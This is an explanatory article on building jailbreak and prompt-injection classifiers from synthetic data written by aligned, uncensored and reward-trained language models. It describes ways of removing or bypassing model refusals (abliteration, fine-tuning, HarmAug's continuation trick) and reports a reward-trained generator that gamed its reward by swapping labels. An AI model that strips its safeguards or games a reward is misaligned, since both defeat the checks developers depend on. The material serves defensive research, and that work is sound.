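# Using uncensored and fine-tuned language models to generate training data for jailbreak and prompt-injection classifiers

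## What is a malicious-prompt classifier, and why does it need synthetic data?

A malicious-prompt classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a machine-learning model that labels text entering or leaving a large language model as malicious or benign. Developers place it beside an assistant, such as a chatbot or coding agent, and the application blocks or reviews whatever the classifier flags. The assistant's developers have usually trained it to refuse certain requests, but people keep finding wordings that get round this safety training. One reason to keep the classifier separate from the assistant is that a company can retrain a small classifier against new wordings far more often than it can retrain a large assistant (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreaksOverTime*).

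A classifier learns from examples, and it needs thousands of malicious ones. Developers rarely have that many real attacks, so they often use a language model, called the generator, to write examples, known as synthetic data. Ordinary chat models tend to refuse, so some developers use uncensored models, which have had their refusals removed.

### Four kinds of malicious prompt

Suppose a bookshop's website has an AI assistant. The shop has instructed it to talk about books, and the shop's policy forbids revealing the endings of detective novels. A customer who asks outright who the murderer is has made a harmful request, which is a plain request for something the policy forbids. (Real policies cover things like weapons and malware.) A customer who wraps the same question in an elaborate pretext, so that the assistant answers it, has written a jailbreak. A customer who tries to replace the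 shop's instructions with new ones, so that the assistant plans a holiday, has written a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack comes from someone other than the customer. For example, a publisher might hide a sentence in its own web page telling any AI system that processes the page to praise the publisher's titles. When a customer asks the assistant to summarise the page, the summary is full of praise.

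The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes similar distinctions based on who the attacker is. Jailbreaks and direct injections come from the system's main user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output, while in a direct injection, the user adds instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt a developer places before every conversation. Indirect injections come from a third party who controls a document, web page or other resource, and the main user is often the victim. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, adds extraction attacks, which are meant to elicit hidden information about the system.

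Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *Prompt injection 101*, from Blue41 at KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and injection as one method of reaching it. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) defines a jailbreak partly by an explicit command to disregard earlier instructions, which many others would classify as direct injection. A developer who combines several public datasets may therefore be mixing different definitions.

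The distinction matters for detection because an injection need not mention anything dangerous, so a classifier that has learned to spot forbidden topics can miss it. A request to forward an invoice is ordinary in an email between colleagues but an attack when someone plants it for the assistant that processes the mailbox. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) calls this "instruction-boundary confusion". NIST traces the weakness to the design of language models, which take in data and instructions through the same channel.

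### Where the classifier sits, and what it is made of

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, a gateway in front of the assistant. The classifier takes one string of text and returns a decision, and the application blocks flagged inputs and forwards the rest unchanged. If the classifier misses an attack, the attack goes through. Wrongly blocking a prompt is also a problem, because the assistant never sees it and can't use context to tell that the user meant no harm.

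A classifier can also check the assistant's reply. A harmful answer looks much the same however the user obtained it, so checking replies helps against unfamiliar jailbreaks. But the assistant has to produce the answer first, and Piet and colleagues point out that such detectors also flag toxic replies to prompts that were not jailbreaks. Some systems check both the prompt and the reply. An agent, which calls tools and acts on the results, needs a further check on what the tools return, because indirect injections arrive there. NIST regards all these classifiers as a supplementary layer because attackers can target them too, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

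The common form that takes the least compute to run is a small text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, with a classification layer on top. One example is SusFactor, made by 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for attacks on language models. It has 560 million parameters, averages the encoder's output over all the tokens (word fragments) of a prompt, and computes a suspicion score between 0 and 1. On a laptop processor, this takes 63 milliseconds for a short prompt and 328 for one that fills its 512-token window. It misses injections that lie beyond the first 512 tokens of a long document. Datta and Rajasekar's encoders have roughly 400 million parameters, and most accept up to 8,192 tokens.

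Other developers fine-tune a full language model to write out a verdict. Examples are WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3, whose larger version has 8 billion. A model of this size can apply a written policy to a prompt, but it costs more to run and takes longer to check each message. Some teams skip the fine-tuning and prompt a general chat model to act as judge.

The third form, a linear probe, leaves the text alone and works on the assistant's internal state. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, its activations. Fomin takes the vector $\mathbf{h}$ from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message and fits a logistic regression:

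$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation, because the assistant produces the activations anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals. When Fomin set the detectors to the same false positive rate, probes beat the Prompt Guard 2 encoder and Llama Guard on indirect injections and attacks on agents. The difference is partly due to input, because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard accept only text, without the description of the available tools that attacks on agents involve.

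### Training and scoring

Developers usually train all three forms by supervised learning, on pairs of a text and a label $y$, where 1 means malicious and 0 benign. For each text the classifier outputs $p$, its estimated probability that the text is malicious. (For a language model that writes its verdict, this is the probability of the word that stands for "malicious".) Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower the average cross-entropy loss over $N$ examples:

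$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

For any one example, only one of the two terms counts. An attack with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and an attack with a score of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Because the formula treats every label as correct, a harmless prompt that an annotator has marked as an attack pushes the classifier towards flagging similar prompts. Developers often reweight the loss, as 0DIN does by class because only 28% of SusFactor's training examples are malicious.

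A score turns into a decision once the developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, above which the application treats a text as an attack. Four measures then describe the result:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks.
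- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either of them is low.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and report the area under that curve, the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

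0DIN's own comparison on JailbreakBench, a public set of attacks, illustrates the trade-off between missing attacks and flagging benign prompts. At the standard threshold, WildGuard missed 1.2% of the attacks and flagged 45% of the benign prompts. Prompt Guard 2 missed 23.7% and flagged 4%, while SusFactor missed 12.1% and flagged 9%. The comparison used only 100 benign prompts, so each one flagged adds a percentage point.

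### Why rare attacks spoil precision

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, and F1 is 0.15. The classifier flags roughly eleven benign prompts for every attack it catches. On a test set with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how common attacks are. AUROC doesn't either, but precision and F1 do, so their values on a balanced test are a poor guide to live traffic. For half of the alerts in the example to be real at the same recall, the false positive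 rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign agent runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are benign cases that resemble attacks.

0DIN puts SusFactor's precision at about 9% when one prompt in a hundred is an attack, and says a higher threshold is the only remedy, which seems too strong. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same calculation for defences against impersonation, suggests checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. It also recommends reporting precision over a range of assumed base rates, because operators seldom know the true rate.

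For these reasons, some researchers fix the false positive rate first and then report recall. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%, and *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold so that at most 1% of 100 benign queries trigger an alarm. But 100 queries are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and the example above depends on that difference.

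### Why real attacks are hard to collect

Rarity also makes training data hard to collect. SusFactor's training set contains 18,939 malicious prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a developer sampling traffic at random would have to sort through about 19 million prompts to find that many. Some sources have a higher share of attacks. Datta and Rajasekar count 204 harmful prompts (2%) among 10,165 in ToxicChat, a public collection of real prompts to a chatbot. Even at that rate, the developer would need over 900,000 prompts.

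Few researchers have access to traffic on this scale. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test on model providers' traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented it. Someone must also label the prompts found in the traffic, which takes money and judgement. Datta and Rajasekar point to a widely used test set that labels a prompt about translating a historical novel as a jailbreak, apparently because the prompt borrows the phrasing of one.

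The collection also becomes outdated. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and ran it on the following months without retraining it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) likewise describes indirect injection as a problem with no one-time solution.

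### What people have written so far

Public contests and games have produced the largest sets of human attacks. Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend a model, yielded over 126,000 attacks, according to Shire and Kim. Players are inventive, but they all pursue the goal that the game sets. In two other well-known games, Gandalf and Mosscap, players try to extract a password from a model under identical instructions, so Fomin merged their datasets into one for testing. Training on thousands of these attempts does little to help a classifier detect a sentence planted in a supplier's email.

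Red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system on its owner's behalf, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for working attacks, produce more skilled attacks but far fewer of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks selected from the AI company Anthropic's bounty programme, the British and American government AI institutes, and academic papers. Each is a template that fits many harmful requests, so the set can yield thousands of prompts, but those prompts would use only 28 methods of attack, 19 of which rely on ciphers. NIST notes that red-team exercises can also miss attacks that someone with more time or luck would find.

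Logged conversations and scraped forums come closest to what ordinary users do, but the raw data has many flaws. Piet and colleagues used such sources to build their set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. Most of the collections had no timestamps, and one that did, JailbreakHub, had so many wrong labels that the team relabelled its jailbreaks by hand. For another part of the set, they sampled prompts from archived copies of a jailbreak-sharing website in proportion to users' votes, so the frequencies reflect popularity on that site rather than actual use.

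The nearest equivalent for indirect injections is the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, among the people who can plant instructions there. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive with 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for known injection patterns. Most of the hits were harmless, largely research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. A language model and then human reviewers filtered the hits, leaving mainly pranks, search-engine manipulation and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Malicious cases were few and crude, although they rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These examples would therefore give a classifier very little training on the sophisticated attacks that its developers worry about most.

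Threat feeds, which security companies compile from fresh submissions and sell, address both skill and age. 0DIN's feed supplied 3,426 attacks for training the SusFactor model, about 5% of the training set. When 0DIN retrained the model without them, its miss rate on JailbreakBench rose from 12.1% to 77.5% and its AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.733. That is a large effect for so few examples, but 0DIN sells the feed it was testing. The losses were also worst on attacks that append optimised strings of characters, which the rest of the training data hardly covered. Outsiders cannot repeat the full experiment because the feed is proprietary. The feed also lacks indirect injections, which 0DIN lists as future work.

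No human source covers the rules of a particular application either. A bank may want to treat a request for computer code as an attack on its customer chatbot, and public datasets have no examples of that. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, faced this problem with a search tool for financial reports at JPMorgan. Their logs had plenty of harmless queries but too few attacks, and they judged human annotation at the necessary scale too expensive. So they had a language model write 500 attacks, half of them specific to the tool, and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on these and 500 real harmless queries. Although it had trained only on synthetic attacks, the classifier recognised real ones. On 581 real queries with human labels, 114 of them unsafe, it reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.92, against 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with a written prompt.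 This is weak evidence because it comes from one internal application, and with attacks at 20% of the test set, the result is a poor guide to precision in live traffic.

Even 0DIN, which has its own supply of expert attacks, takes 15,000 of its 18,939 malicious examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset written by language models. A generator can produce thousands of attacks of a chosen kind within days, including kinds that nobody has yet tried on the application. Each one already has a provisional label because the developer asked for an attack.

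## Which language models will write the attacks, and does the choice matter?

Developers have used six kinds of generator, which differ in who can obtain them, what they cost and how often they refuse to write harmful text.

| Generator | Who can use it | Main cost | Refusals | Typical weakness of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model that hears a defensive purpose | Anyone | Fees or hardware | Vary by model and topic | Gaps in the most sensitive categories |
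| Aligned model with its refusal bypassed | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Hardware | Few, if the bypass works | Some texts are harmless |
| Base model, without chat training | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Hardware | No training to refuse | Depends on good examples to continue |
| Uncensored open-weight model | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Hardware | Fewer than before, but often not zero | Some models follow instructions badly |
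| Helpful-only model | The company that trained it | Training and securing a separate model | Few | Outsiders cannot check it |
| Model trained to find attacks | Anyone able to train a model | Repeated training runs | Depend on the starting model | Exploits flaws in the reward |

Companies that train helpful-only models keep them internal. Anthropic has used one to write training data for its own classifiers, but outside developers have to choose among the other kinds of model. An uncensored model costs about as much to run as the aligned model it came from, so the cost of a dataset depends largely on how often the model refuses.

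### Asking an aligned model

Some aligned models will write attacks without any trick. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) trained IBM's classifiers partly on text from two ordinary Mixtral chat models. They divided harm into four broad categories, 13 subcategories and a set of finer topics, and had the models write plain harmful requests for each topic. The same models then rewrote these requests as jailbreaks, using 24 strategies from earlier research, either one or three at a time. For this step, the team told the models that researchers would use the results to find and fix weaknesses in language models.

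Hosted commercial models can be harder to use for this. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish classifier for five categories of harmful text and generated extra examples with gpt-5-chat through Microsoft's Azure cloud. They obtained 340 prompts about crime, and 272 about sex after discarding 12 refusals. For self-harm, Azure's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. Rather than circumvent the filter, the team wrote a program that assembled 200 prompts from sentence templates. Because the filter is separate from the model, even a model that never refused would have produced few examples behind it. The filter also caused the largest shortfall in the category that most needed extra examples, since self-harm had the fewest training examples of the five.

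The synthetic prompts made up about 5% of the training set. When Górski and colleagues removed all of them, the macro F1 on an outside test set fell from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest drop in their ten ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time). So aligned models and templates can supply useful data, though the size of the benefit is uncertain because 505 of the 520 test prompts concern crime and only four are vulgar. They also report that the F1 for crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985 after they added the 340 synthetic crime prompts. But an earlier version of their classifier without those prompts also scored 0.985, as would a classifier that labelled every prompt in the test set as crime.

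### What removing refusals changes

There are two common ways to make an uncensored model. One is to fine-tune an aligned model on data that contains harmful answers or has had every refusal removed. The other, often called abliteration, is to edit the model's weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusal. Both make the model less likely to refuse a request while preserving most of what it learned before safety training.

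Uncensored models are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025), a study of their criminal use, traced how 17,104 models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from one another and from known datasets. It classified 11,598 of them as uncensored, and tests of 84 of these, picked at random, confirmed the label in every case. However, the study's definition is broad enough to include its most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that was never trained to refuse requests.

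*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) applied both methods to six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of 323 harmful requests that each model refused, and its average relative loss on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

| Model | Refusals: original | After fine-tuning | After editing | Ability lost: fine-tuning | Ability lost: editing |
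|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

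An "uncensored" model may still refuse many requests. Editing cut Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 98% to 10%, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 still refused 71% of requests after the same editing. Two of the models refused fewer than half of requests before any editing.

The two methods differ more in their side effects. Fine-tuning reduced the models' measured ability by 13.4% on average, and editing reduced it by 2.2%. Losing the ability to follow instructions matters most for a generator, because developers specify the topic, style, language and format of each example. On a standard test of this skill, Llama 3.1 scored 79.9 originally, 30.9 after fine-tuning and 80.3 after editing. Fine-tuning also raised the rate of inaccurate conversation summaries by 41 percentage points on average, which could be a problem for a developer who wants paraphrases that keep an attack's meaning. Halloran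 tried only one fine-tuning recipe, so another might do less damage.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) relies on editing much larger models. It compares four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with their edited copies to measure the downsides of safety training for users of different languages. It assumes, based on earlier work, that editing leaves other abilities mostly intact.

Halloran also tested how well the models write jailbreaks. Each one attacked two aligned models on 200 harmful goals, with up to 20 attempts per goal, while a third model scored the replies. The original, aligned models succeeded on 56% of goals on average, the fine-tuned models on 53% and the edited models on 67%. Editing raised the success rate in all twelve pairings of attacker and target, and fine-tuning lowered it in six. The result for the original models matters just as much to a developer, because they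 wrote working jailbreaks for more than half of the goals when run inside an automated attack program. Halloran did not train a classifier, so these results don't show whether one would learn more from the edited models' attacks.

### HarmAug: bypassing an aligned model's refusal

Lee, Seong and colleagues (*HarmAug*, October 2024) trained classifiers on the output of different generators. They wanted a classifier small enough to run on a phone, so they used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher was Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with 435 million. Students trained only on WildGuardMix, an existing labelled dataset, tend to do worse than large models. The team attributed this to a lack of variety in the harmful instructions, so they generated more of them.

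1. Gemma 1.1 2B, an aligned chat model with 2 billion parameters, saw a few examples from the dataset and wrote 100,000 new harmful instructions.
2. An aligned model, Llama 3 8B, wrote a refusal to each instruction. A second model, which someone had fine-tuned on a small set of harmful examples, wrote a harmful reply. The team also kept a copy of each instruction with no reply, so that the student would learn to judge prompts alone.
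3. Llama Guard 3 labelled each of the three versions as harmful if it put the probability of harm above 0.5.
4. The student trained on WildGuardMix and the synthetic examples together.

Gemma usually refused the first step when simply asked, producing an instruction in 13.02% of 10,000 attempts. The team then used a bypass that essentially makes the model continue as though it had already agreed, and the rate rose to 96.81%. Generating 100,000 instructions would take about 768,000 attempts without the bypass and 103,000 with it. Both rates count every output that contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so they measure how often the model cooperated, not how often the text was harmful. The third step partly makes up for this, because Llama Guard 3 can label innocent text as harmless, making it a benign example instead of a mislabelled attack.

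For each example, the student minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for "harmful" and "harmless", $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy against the recorded label. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They got the best results after rounding the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1, which turns the first term into a cross-entropy against the teacher's label. For a synthetic example, the recorded label is also the teacher's label, so the two terms become identical. The student therefore copies Llama Guard 3's labels for the new instructions, including the wrong ones.

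The team tested the student on four public benchmarks and averaged the results of three training runs. They report F1 and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall at every threshold. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common harmful examples are in the test. The synthetic data raised average F1 from 0.7274 to 0.7357 and average AUPRC from 0.7962 to 0.8362. The student's F1 was higher than its teacher's (0.7080) and slightly lower than that of the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard (0.7479). The student cost about a quarter as much to run as Llama Guard 3.

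Almost all of the gain in AUPRC came from the two benchmarks that contain prompts without replies. AUPRC rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat. It changed by less than 0.01 on HarmBench and WildGuardMix, where the classifier judges a prompt and reply together, and the change on WildGuardMix was a decrease. The student had already trained on examples from WildGuardMix, which may explain why more data did not help there.

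Lee and colleagues also grouped the instructions by similarity. They found 65 clusters in the original data and 332 after adding the synthetic instructions, which they take as a sign of greater diversity. The new text does seem to cover more subjects, but a larger collection tends to form more clusters, and the comparison does not correct for size. As the number of synthetic instructions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, each further batch helped less. The team thinks repetition may be the reason.

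### Six generators on the same task

To test whether the generator matters, the team repeated the experiment with five other language models in Gemma's place. They also tried two alternatives, EDA and GFN. EDA makes new examples without a language model, by swapping, deleting and inserting words in existing ones. GFN trains a generator to write natural-sounding text that a safety classifier scores as harmful.

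| Source of extra training data | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7274 | 0.7962 |
| EDA (word changes) | 0.7133 | 0.8161 |
| GFN (reward-trained generator) | 0.7276 | 0.8050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.7348 | 0.8122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.7345 | 0.8194 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.7342 | 0.8207 |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B, chat | 0.7295 | 0.8223 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 0.7386 | 0.8213 |
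| Gemma 1.1 2B, chat | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |

The uncensored, fine-tuned Llama 2 has the highest F1, and Gemma has the highest AUPRC, but neither lead is strong evidence of a better generator. Llama 2 leads by 0.0029 in average F1, but it is 0.031 ahead on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.018 behind on WildGuardMix, so a different choice of benchmarks could reverse the order. Gemma's lead of 0.0149 in AUPRC comes mostly from ToxicChat, where it scored 0.755 and Llama 2 scored 0.705. With three runs per generator, chance could account for differences of this size in the averages.

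The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals. All six language models received the same instructions, including the bypass, so the aligned ones were no longer refusing much. Llama 2 and Gemma also differ in maker, size and training data. The closest to a controlled pair is Llama 3.1 with and without chat training, where F1 differs by 0.0003 and AUPRC by 0.0072. A base model has no training to refuse and often follows instructions poorly, but it continues patterns well, and the prompt included examples for it to follow. A cleaner experiment would remove one model's refusals and train classifiers on equal numbers of usable examples from the original and modified versions.

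Even so, the results suggest that a developer doesn't need an uncensored model for this task. Every language model in the table improved both averages, and the smallest, an aligned model, did about as well as any. Lee and colleagues say that all six beat the alternatives on average. That is true for F1, but the Llama 3.1 base model has a lower AUPRC than EDA, which needs no generator.

The differences are probably this small for two reasons. Llama Guard 3 labels everything, so a generator that doesn't follow its instructions does limited damage. The task is also easy, because the models write short, plain harmful requests. Elaborate jailbreaks take more skill, and Halloran's edited models wrote them better than the originals did. HarmAug does not test generators on jailbreaks or prompt injections, and all six of its models date from 2024 or earlier.

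### Rewarding a generator for fooling the classifier

A developer can train the generator to write whatever the current classifier gets wrong, instead of choosing a more willing model. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, did this with an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they chose because it would write harmful queries in several languages. They started from about 2 million labelled examples, 81% of them in English. For each example, the generator wrote eight new versions in a target language, meant to keep the original label. A classifier with half a billion parameters then classified every version. They added the misclassified versions to the next classifier's training set and trained the generator to favour them.

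The generator's reward for a text is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on it, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. Training is therefore a game in which the generator is updated to raise the classifier's average loss and the classifier is updated to lower it, with a penalty on the generator for drifting too far from its starting point. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that repeated updates converge to it if the penalty is suitably chosen. The proof assumes that each new text has its intended label.

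Their finished classifier averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, against 63.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B. It is hard to tell how much the reward contributed. The largest improvements came in French, German and Spanish after the first round of synthetic data, 87% of which was not in English. According to the published algorithm, the generator writes that first round before receiving any reward. Adding data in languages that lacked it, and keeping only the classifier's mistakes, could explain the improvement without any reward training. The main experiments also include no aligned generator, so they don't show what the uncensored one added.

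The assumption about labels is a weak point in practice. Suppose the developer asks for an attack and the generator writes a subtle one, which the classifier rates as 30% likely to be an attack. The reward is about 1.2. If the generator writes a harmless question instead, the classifier correctly rates it as 1% likely to be an attack, and the reward is 4.6. The generator gets a higher reward for ignoring the request, and a harmless question enters the training set labeled "attack".

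*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened at Apple. The team fine-tuned an uncensored version of Mistral 7B on examples that were hard for a 300-million-parameter classifier, then trained it further with the classifier's loss as the reward. After each stage, they used the model to generate 10,000 examples, retrained the classifier on them, and tested it on ToxicChat.

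| Extra training data for the classifier | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| From the generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| From the generator after one round of reward training | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| From the generator after two rounds of reward training | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning on hard examples improved the ranking of prompts but lowered F1. Reward training did not help in the first round and clearly hurt results in the second. The team read the output and found that the generator had begun to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. The generator soon collapsed into mostly repeated words and symbols under reinforcement-learning methods that held it less closely to its starting point.

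A reward for fooling the classifier therefore needs a separate check that each text still fits its label. GFN avoids this problem by rewarding text that a safety classifier already considers harmful, but a new classifier may learn little from such text, and GFN scored below all six prompted models in HarmAug's comparison. Lakara and colleagues reward realism instead. Their system for the JPMorgan search tool rewards the generator for synthetic queries that a second language model cannot easily distinguish from real ones.

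### Willingness is not variety

A model that never refuses may still keep writing the same few things. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) studied a related task, training models to rewrite abusive messages politely. Models trained on abuse written by language models did worse than those trained on abuse written by people, and the paper attributes this to the generated text's narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 different insults. One generator, Qwen3 32B, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data.

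A larger generator may not produce more varied attacks. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured how much the wording of responses overlaps within a collection, using ordinary text rather than attacks. Human responses scored 89 and synthetic ones 80, where higher means more varied, with no significant difference between small, medium and large models. As the collections grew, vocabulary also expanded much faster in human text than in text from any of the models.

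Some developers respond by using many generators. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) had 74 open-source models write training data for one set of classifiers. Each model received definitions of the risks and wrote pairs of similar examples, one risky and one harmless. This reduces dependence on any one model's writing patterns, but models can share patterns. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, the outputs of different models had nearly the same diversity of meaning, and all were less diverse than human text.

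Filtering the generated queries may matter more than which model writes them. In another experiment, Ilin and colleagues used an uncensored Mixtral model to help produce 1 million synthetic queries. Training on all of them gave an F1 of 0.55 on ToxicChat, lower than the 0.59 from training on 100,000. Keeping only the queries most similar to real ToxicChat examples raised F1 to 0.77. That gain of 0.22 is far larger than the 0.009 difference between the best and worst language models in HarmAug's comparison. However, the two experiments used different classifiers, and the filter relied on real examples from the same collection as the test, which a developer with no real traffic would not have.

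## How is a labelled corpus built, step by step?

A generator's raw output is not ready to use as training data because it contains refusals, repeats, off-topic text, and harmless questions where the developer asked for attacks. Most developers turn it into a labelled corpus through some version of the steps below, though few take all of them and some repeat the middle ones.

| Step | What the developer does | What goes wrong without it |
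|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Lists the harms and attacks that count as malicious | Whole subjects are missing and nobody notices |
| Seeds | Collects real or hand-written examples to imitate | The text reads unlike anything a user would type |
| Cells | Divides the work by topic, label and style | The generator writes the same few things over and over |
| Generation | Orders a set number of texts for each cell | Common topics crowd out rare ones |
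| Rejection | Removes refusals, off-topic text and text that contradicts its label | Harmless text enters the training set as an attack |
| Deduplication | Removes copies and near-copies | A few texts count many times over |
| Variation | Adds translations and altered spellings | The classifier misses attacks in another language or spelling |
| Decontamination | Removes text that also occurs in test sets | Test scores partly measure memory |

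### Taxonomy

With a taxonomy, a developer can count the examples in each category and see which categories are nearly empty. Earlier open classifiers had about 9 to 14 categories, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier from Astroware AI. Astroware wrote 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories, with examples generated separately for each.

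The categories are divided this finely because a generator given only the name of a broad category may not cover every subject in it. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, started from a published taxonomy with 6 categories and 32 sub-categories, and found that it put some serious subjects in a catch-all sub-category. They therefore used a language model to split the 32 sub-categories into 320 narrower ones.

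A long taxonomy can still have gaps. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that its 185 kinds of risk cover 8 of the 10 risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications, 8 of the 17 on its list of threats to agents, and 6 of the 10 on its list for agentic applications. Its developers deliberately left out the rest because a classifier that reads one message at a time cannot detect them.

A taxonomy also reflects its designers' policy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) notes that its categories include politics and religion, where each company must decide for itself what counts as unsafe. A developer with a different policy would have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier.

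### Seeds and cells

Generators tend to repeat themselves, which researchers call mode collapse. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier method that produced many queries with the same opening phrase or format. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that freely generated prompts are cleaner and more uniform than real ones, so a classifier looks more accurate on them than it will be on live traffic.

Seeds counter this by giving the model something specific to imitate. In *BELLS-O* (2026), which used the method to make a test set, an uncensored model with 24 billion parameters read hand-written examples for each category of harm and sorted them into subtypes. It then wrote five new examples that covered the subtypes, along with instructions for the generator. The generator wrote prompts in batches of 15, and most categories had 60 prompts before filtering.

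Without using seeds, Kumar and colleagues had an uncensored model write articles, blog posts and similar texts on each narrow category, then had a second model extract queries from those texts. The queries cover a wider range because a long article mentions sub-tasks and circumstances that no taxonomy lists. They chose the uncensored model after two others refused many of the tasks.

Cells force variety by changing the instruction itself. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a simple grid for dialogues about cybersecurity and chemical harm. A helpful-only model received every combination of 10 personas, 200 scenarios and 2 labels ("block" or "allow"), and wrote up to 15 dialogues for each:

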